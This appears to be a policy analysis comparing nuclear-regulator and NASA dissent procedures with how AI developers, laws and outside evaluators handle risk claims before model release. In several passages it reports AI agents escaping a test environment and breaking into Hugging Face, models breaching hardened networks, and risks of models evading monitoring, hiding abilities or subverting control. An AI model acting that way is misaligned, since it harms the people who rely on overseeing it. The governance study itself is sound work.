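Spending more effort on more serious problems is reasonable, but a dissenter is often disputing the estimate that makes the problem look minor. If the agency uses that estimate to rank the dissent, it assumes the dissenter is wrong before anyone has looked.

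In the Oconee dam case, for example, Duke put the annual chance of a dam failure at 1 in 77,000, and NRC staff later put it at 1 in 3,600. Suppose Duke's figure had been the agency's official position and an engineer had filed a DPO arguing for the higher one. A tool that used the official figure would have ranked the case about twenty times less urgent than the engineer thought.

One way to avoid taking sides is to average the two estimates, weighted by *q*, a rough chance that the dissenter is right:

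frequency for ranking = (1 − *q*) × official estimate + *q* × dissenter's estimate

If *q* is only 1 in 10, the dam's failure frequency is about 1 in 25,000 a year, three times the official figure. If *q* is 1 in 3, the frequency reaches 1 in 10,000, the level at which the NRC's draft guidance would put an event in the design basis. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how seriously someone takes the dissenter, which the review is meant to determine.

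Letting the dissenter set the ranking would not work either, because anyone could get a full review by writing down a large enough number, and the most confident people would get the most attention. The old form asked for the dissenter's rating but treated it as one opinion among several.

Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. He said that many of the disputes "are not all that safety significant" and that the agency did not want to spend years on unimportant ones. His argument is partly convincing. A panel member who worked on a case one day a week over the old 75-day period spent 15 working days on it, and someone working on it full time can do the same in three weeks. A serious dissent also gets an answer sooner, which helps anyone living near the plant if the dissenter is right.

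But reviewers can't always control how long evidence takes to arrive. At Susquehanna, the power company had to do a new calculation to answer the NRC staff's question about earthquakes. A DPO panel that needs a similar calculation, or a laboratory's help, could easily spend 21 business days waiting for it. Under the old rules, the head of the Office of Enforcement could extend the deadline. The rules also included a warning against a "schedule-driven process" that ignores the safety significance and complexity of the issue.

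The new targets are short even for the most serious cases. The upper limit for a DPO is less than a sixth of the old goal and only ten business days longer than the lower limit. The ADVANCE Act's principle justifies spending less time on minor disputes, but it does not explain why a major one should be finished in a month.

The check for repeated issues rightly spares reviewers from answering the same memo every year, but it has a similar weakness. It can exclude an issue that managers once rejected without examining it. Creswell's supervisors thought they had already settled his concerns, at least one of which turned out to matter a great deal. It would be safer to treat an issue as addressed only if someone has answered it on its technical merits, and to let the dissenter explain why that answer falls short.

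The NRC gets so few cases that it could fix much of this with little extra work. It could rank each dissent by how much it would matter if the dissenter were right, and use a lower ranking only when reviewers can point to a specific error. Someone outside the office that produced the disputed position could do the ranking, and the dissenter could challenge it. The agency could also give one or two low-ranked cases a full review each year. If those reviews kept finding real problems, the NRC would know that the tool was ranking some cases too low. Without such a check, it would have little chance of finding out, because a mistaken low ranking leads to a short review, which is less likely to expose the mistake.

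### NASA's formal dissent

In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle *Columbia*'s left wing during launch, and NASA engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras or satellites. Managers did not pursue the pictures because they had already ranked foam strikes as a minor maintenance problem, though the pictures might have changed that ranking. The wing failed on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

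NASA later set up a formal dissent process, one of six federal dissent channels covered in Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* (2020). Under NASA's rules for space flight programmes, a person who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. The two sides then write a joint account of the facts, with each side's reasons and recommendation. This account goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. When time is short, the two sides can make their case in person.

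NASA also gives its engineering, safety and medical authorities chains of command and funding that are separate from the projects they oversee. An engineer who objects can therefore get support from a senior person who does not answer to the project manager.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" before a flight of the shuttle *Discovery* because they were worried about foam coming off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, knew who disagreed and why, and decided to launch. The two officials did not try to stop him, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* landed safely, but one safe flight does not show that the officials were wrong about the foam.

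NASA does not require an independent panel, so in that respect the NRC's process is more thorough. The NRC would still benefit from adding NASA's joint statement. If both sides had to write down their estimates of the risk before anyone ranked the case, the next manager up could see that the ranking was in dispute.

### Reprisal and results

These routes only help if people are willing to use them. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of whether fear of reprisal kept its staff quiet. The study found that perceptions of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a "chilled work environment", where people are afraid to speak up.

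Lochbaum, the former Susquehanna engineer, had requested the study. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) drew the conclusion stated in the title, which the study had avoided. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The NRC's 2023 directive defines a chilling effect as a *reasonable perception* that speaking up will bring suppression or reprisal, so an agency can have one even if managers never punish anybody. The study argued that perception matters as much as reality, because an employee who wrongly blames a poor appraisal on having filed a dissent may still warn colleagues not to file one. On that view, Lochbaum's reading is fair if the fear was reasonable and widespread, but the study did not establish how widespread it was.

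The public version of the study omits the best evidence on this point, the survey answers from people who had filed nonconcurrences and DPOs. The NRC blacked out these answers because there were so few that readers might have worked out who gave them. Renee Pedersen, who wrote the study, had managed both programmes for years and retired the month it circulated inside the agency. She had reason to defend them, which makes her criticisms more credible, though her study did not assess how well the programmes worked. Utility Dive noted that the Better Government Association had warned in December 2017 that the NRC played down its employees' safety concerns.

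The Project On Government Oversight reviewed six agencies and found that many federal employees considered dissent channels a waste of time and feared retaliation. Some who had used the channels said they had faced no retaliation. The group found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration.

The NRC's rules make it hard to count how often dissent succeeds. If managers change a draft and the objector then agrees to sign, the official copy must not show that there was a nonconcurrence. The agency keeps the form in its records, but the public may never see it. A DPO that the dissenter withdraws after a good settlement stays internal, and an informal talk may leave no record. The disputes that staff fought to the end are probably the easiest to find, and managers were least willing to concede those. A short list of public successes therefore does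 not show that dissent rarely works, but the NRC has published little evidence that it does work. The agency could report each year how many dissents led to a change, without naming anyone.

### The loss of senior staff

Commissioner Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that senior staff had left the NRC. They were among 510 employees the agency had lost in 16 months, while hiring only 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Crowell was also worried about burnout among the remaining staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

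Others are less concerned. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the agency's changes, summarizes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NRC's headcount fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. It dismissed only four people, and about nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned. Most of the officials and outside groups the auditors spoke to were not worried about safety or timely reviews. By the spring, the agency was hiring more people than it lost.

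Those opinions concern the agency's work as a whole, and dissents put unusual demands on a small number of people. A DPO panel needs a senior chair, preferably from another office, and members who understand the subject but had no part in the disputed position. Under the new timetable, they must also set aside all other work for several weeks. In a narrow field such as dam failure, a few retirements could leave the NRC with nobody who meets all these conditions.

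## How AI risk claims reach deployment decisions

No agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The company that builds a model usually writes the analysis of its dangers and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders can dispute the analysis, but they often see it after the decision and with passages removed.

### Who writes the analysis and who decides

The leading developers have published safety frameworks. These set capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the developer plans to have in place when a model crosses one.

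Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a risk report, a published assessment of the serious risks the company's models pose, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors.

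Anthropic's board and trust must approve a report themselves only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. A marginal-risk argument holds that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already create much of it. A nuclear operator could not defend a weak safety case by pointing to a less safe plant elsewhere. Anthropic was closer to the nuclear approach under its first policy, when it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with more limited ones, reasoning that if careful companies stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which may be correct but is an argument every developer can make about the others.

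OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical" capability. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the safeguards, but top management makes the final decisions, which the board can reverse. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case before the release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. An internal governance body judges whether the case is good enough.

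Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only in limited circumstances, such as when the report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The reviewer gets the report at about the same time as the board and has 30 days to comment. By contrast, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reports before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants a permit.

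### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
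| Risks | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, unsupervised crimes by a model or loss of control | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus others the company identifies |
| Due at release | A public report that summarises the risk assessments | A report to the EU's AI Office, which the company can sometimes complete slightly later |
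| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, a condition similar to the "reasonably foreseeable" test in American environmental law. It lets developers choose how to assess these risks but forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send summaries to the state describing the risks from models they use internally. The EU code is more demanding and requires a company to model how each harm could come about, estimate its likelihood and severity, and compare the result with limits it set beforehand. The company must normally bring in independent evaluators as well.

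Neither regime requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. After release, the European Commission can impose fines or, in serious cases, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Other American states are adding duties, including annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028, but Congress has not passed any of the proposals for mandatory pre-release evaluations, according to Tam's *United States*.

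American practice has been stricter than the law. In June 2026 an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Yet later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly, and officials approved access customer by customer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, wrote that the worries about hacking behind this decision had already blocked Anthropic's Fable model.

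The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) described the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system and noted that it was still unclear which models it covered. An outsider with an alarming analysis can read what the NRC requires of an admissible objection, but could not look up what the unpublished White House framework required.

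On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord with voluntary commitments on model controls and audits (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could find that a company broke its own rules, but under the accord that finding would not legally block a release.

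### Scenarios outside the framework

Companies exclude scenarios mainly when they decide what a framework or report will cover. Anthropic's August risk report did not treat cyberattacks as one of its core threats. Mowshowitz wrote that he understood the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but he thought the company needed to deal with it in practice. Anthropic does test its models' hacking skills elsewhere. But hacking also bears on a danger that the report does cover, misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned model that could break into the company's monitoring systems would be harder to catch.

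In April 2025 OpenAI dropped large-scale manipulation of people from its framework for assessing models before release, and said it would handle the problem through usage rules. Three months later, the EU code listed harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess that risk for European regulators.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories" for dangers it does not yet know how to measure, such as models that copy themselves or hide their abilities during tests. This accommodates poorly understood scenarios better than the NRC's generic issues programme, which rejects questions that need long-term research. But OpenAI has no threshold that would force it to act on a scenario in the research list.

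### OpenAI's Critical threshold

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded from a few days of tests and from expert assessments that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is an unusually clear case of a developer disclosing a possible risk before confirming it. The wording also put the burden of proof on the claim that Astra was below the Critical level, since OpenAI did not wait to show that the model had reached it.

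*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence about Astra as preliminary and said the company was strengthening its safeguards. Around the same time, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had got into outside systems during an internal hacking test.

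The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying without naming an event that would ground it. OpenAI had named an event that would trigger a pause, and it led to a costly one within two weeks. Still, a company that has to write its response after the event occurs will do so while a valuable product awaits release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published strong evidence about the threshold in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had hardened this cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models took it over in every completed run without human help, and did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

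The test favoured the models in three ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more starting access than intended. The institute therefore did not show that the models could have broken in from the intended starting point, though they still had to find their own way through a hardened network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. If it had the same extra access, that access alone cannot explain why the other models succeeded.

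The institute concluded that its findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Switching off the safeguards was reasonable for that purpose, because the rating concerns what a model can do. A release decision also depends on how well the safeguards work and whether a company would notice an attack, and a result from this range can't establish either.

### A trial with 153 novices

Many AI risk claims start from test scores, but answering hard virology questions does not show that a model could help a beginner at a laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested for such help in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of harmless tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from genetic material. About half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet,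 and the rest could use only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (about 5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. With so few successes, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed even a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

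The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about experienced people, who might need help with only one difficult step, and no direct evidence about later models. Anthropic had tightened its protections against biological misuse in May 2025, a month before the trial began, because it could not rule out that its newest model had reached the relevant threshold. The trial doesn't show that this was a mistake, because a precaution against rare misuse can be worthwhile even if AI help makes no difference to the great majority of novices.

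AI models change while such experiments are running. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A trial of last year's model becomes less informative with each new release, whereas a steam explosion test from 1990 still applies to the same molten fuel.

### What a safety case adds

A test score shows how a model did on a set of tasks, but in a safety case the developer has to argue from such scores that the model will not cause a catastrophe if the company deploys it in a certain way. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished several kinds of argument that a developer could use:

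- the model is not capable of causing the harm;
- monitoring and restrictions would stop it;
- the model could do harm but can be trusted not to;
- more capable AI advisers, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

Early safety cases relied mostly on the first kind, which is becoming harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, reports that by August the company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. The company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" but sounded less sure of it, and raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed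 a gap, unnoticed for eleven months, in the filters that screen for help with weapons.

A safety case is easier to critique than a rating because a critic can dispute a particular step. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several Anthropic reports this way. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) later reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

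METR (2026) was much more critical of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, concluding that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how much its staff gained from AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. A reviewer can make such an objection without evidence that the risk is high, because it concerns whether the conclusion follows.

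The February report also depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not judge whether Anthropic should have left it out. Limits on what reviewers can see and publish can therefore restrict which steps of a safety case they can challenge. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

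### Whether Anthropic's progress had doubled

Anthropic considers its automated research threshold crossed if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. To meet the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would otherwise have, and automation must plausibly explain much of the increase. The baseline cannot be lower than the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed significantly.

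"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make a model's training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for their company's computers.

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two"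 would have been more informative.

The public wording was defensible as a best estimate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger becomes serious.

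METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

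The clearest public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An outsider who looked only at released models would have missed part of the change.

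METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. By that estimate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the index, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the baseline. Anthropic could still reach its threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

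In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The estimate and a twofold speedup of whole projects could both be roughly right, because if AI makes just over half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project takes half as long.

METR's estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low for the coming year if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

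Whether Anthropic met the threshold depends on how one reads it. The best estimate of 1.9 is just under 2. The NRC's proposed guidance would compare a cutoff with the upper 95 percent bound, and under a similar rule Anthropic would exceed the threshold because its interval reaches 2.8. The word "expect" makes the question easier, because a company at 1.9 that is still accelerating can reasonably expect to pass 2. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

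Meeting the threshold makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports, and Anthropic plans stronger security and closer monitoring of its internal AI development at this level. The threshold does not automatically stop a release. Anthropic promises to delay a model when there is no strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

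METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

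His second reason resembles the NRC's for withholding flood heights at Oconee, and it is fairly strong, since a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it decided how much to keep secret even though it benefits from secrecy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence, which would let legislators examine it without giving it to competitors.

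Faster AI development also makes reviews go out of date sooner. METR published its verdict on the July models 16 weeks after the date the risk report covered. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in more than seven months.

### Whether anyone can put a probability on catastrophe

Developers' ratings of "low" or "very low" have no numbers attached, and some critics think nobody should attach any. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of AI wiping out humanity rest on personal judgment. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but AI extinction has no past cases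 to count and no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a better justification than personal judgment.

Experts' judgments differ a great deal. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. It is also hard to tell from experience who is right. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, it would take about 230 years without a catastrophe to favour the second by ten to one. Forecasters with a good record on elections or product launches may not be as accurate about events this rare.

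The objection that nobody can justify an estimate of 3 percent applies equally to a reassuring estimate of one in a million. A developer that calls the risk "very low" is also making a probability claim. The objection is weaker against capability thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute did not need to estimate the chance of human extinction to establish that two models took over a hardened network.

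Others reply that waiting for stronger evidence is also a decision. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued that industries have often used demands for strong evidence to delay regulation, and that developers control much of the evidence about AI. They favoured rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may impose useless measures, while waiting may leave society unprepared for a sudden danger.

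A little algebra shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *q* be the chance that the danger is real, and *r* the chance that a real danger causes harm *H* before the evidence arrives. Protection costs *K*. Acting now costs *K* whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if it is false and *K* + *rH* if it is real, so waiting is cheaper when:

*q* × *r* × *H* < (1 − *q*) × *K*

If *q* is 1 in 100 and *r* is 1 in 10, waiting is cheaper as long as the harm, *H*, is less than 990 times the cost of protection, *K*. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, that limit rises to about 100,000 times the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to the case for acting early, which depends on the same uncertain probability. But the cost of protection matters as much as the probability. A government can justify making a company report its risk assessments under almost any seriously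 proposed value of *q*, because *K* is tiny compared with *H*. Stopping a useful model for a year costs far more, so the disagreement over *q* matters much more for that decision.

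## Routing dissent about AI risk before a model is released

An NRC engineer who thinks a risk estimate is wrong can file a form, and the agency has to answer it. Engineers at AI companies aren't guaranteed an answer. Company policies let staff raise concerns, and some laws protect people who report a danger, but no law requires anyone to settle the technical disagreement before the model is released.

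### Internal channels and whistleblower law

In 2024 Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the officer in charge of it, and to send complaints about that officer to the board. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns the same year, after a dispute over exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework directs employees to that policy if they think the company is breaking the framework. These channels mainly suit complaints about broken rules and are awkward for a researcher who thinks the company followed every rule but still misjudged the risk.

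California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish or gag a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger, so an unvetted analysis can qualify. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors at least quarterly.

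The law's main gap is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who finds an alarming test result may not qualify, and contractors and outside evaluators do not. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but mainly when they report lawbreaking. Quarterly briefings are also too infrequent for a model that is due for release in three weeks.

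The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and people who work for contractors, and in some circumstances it also protects them if they go to the press. Someone who fears a danger that the Act permits gets less protection, because the directive applies to breaches.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators have tested unreleased models for years. Before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's hacking, deception and ability to work alone for long periods. But evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

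In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. But Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic shares architecture details case by case.

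OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how models behave; and Goodfire, which examines their internal workings. The table shows how much narrower these agreements are.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
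| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Independent, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing public about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

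Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Apollo's assessors, for example, can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses the interviewees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

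Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also weakens interviews as a route for dissent, because a worried employee's account may need the company's attestation before it can be published. Apollo did secure the right to disclose when OpenAI refuses to attest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo has already used that freedom. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

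METR has a similar right at Anthropic and can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the weapons chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Just before a release, delaying an assessment can matter as much as redacting it, and OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed a week after its work inside the company ended, which suggests that Anthropic's redactions did not take long.

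### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

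OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, that it never fires people for raising concerns, and that it would not discuss individual cases further.

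The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was fired over how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

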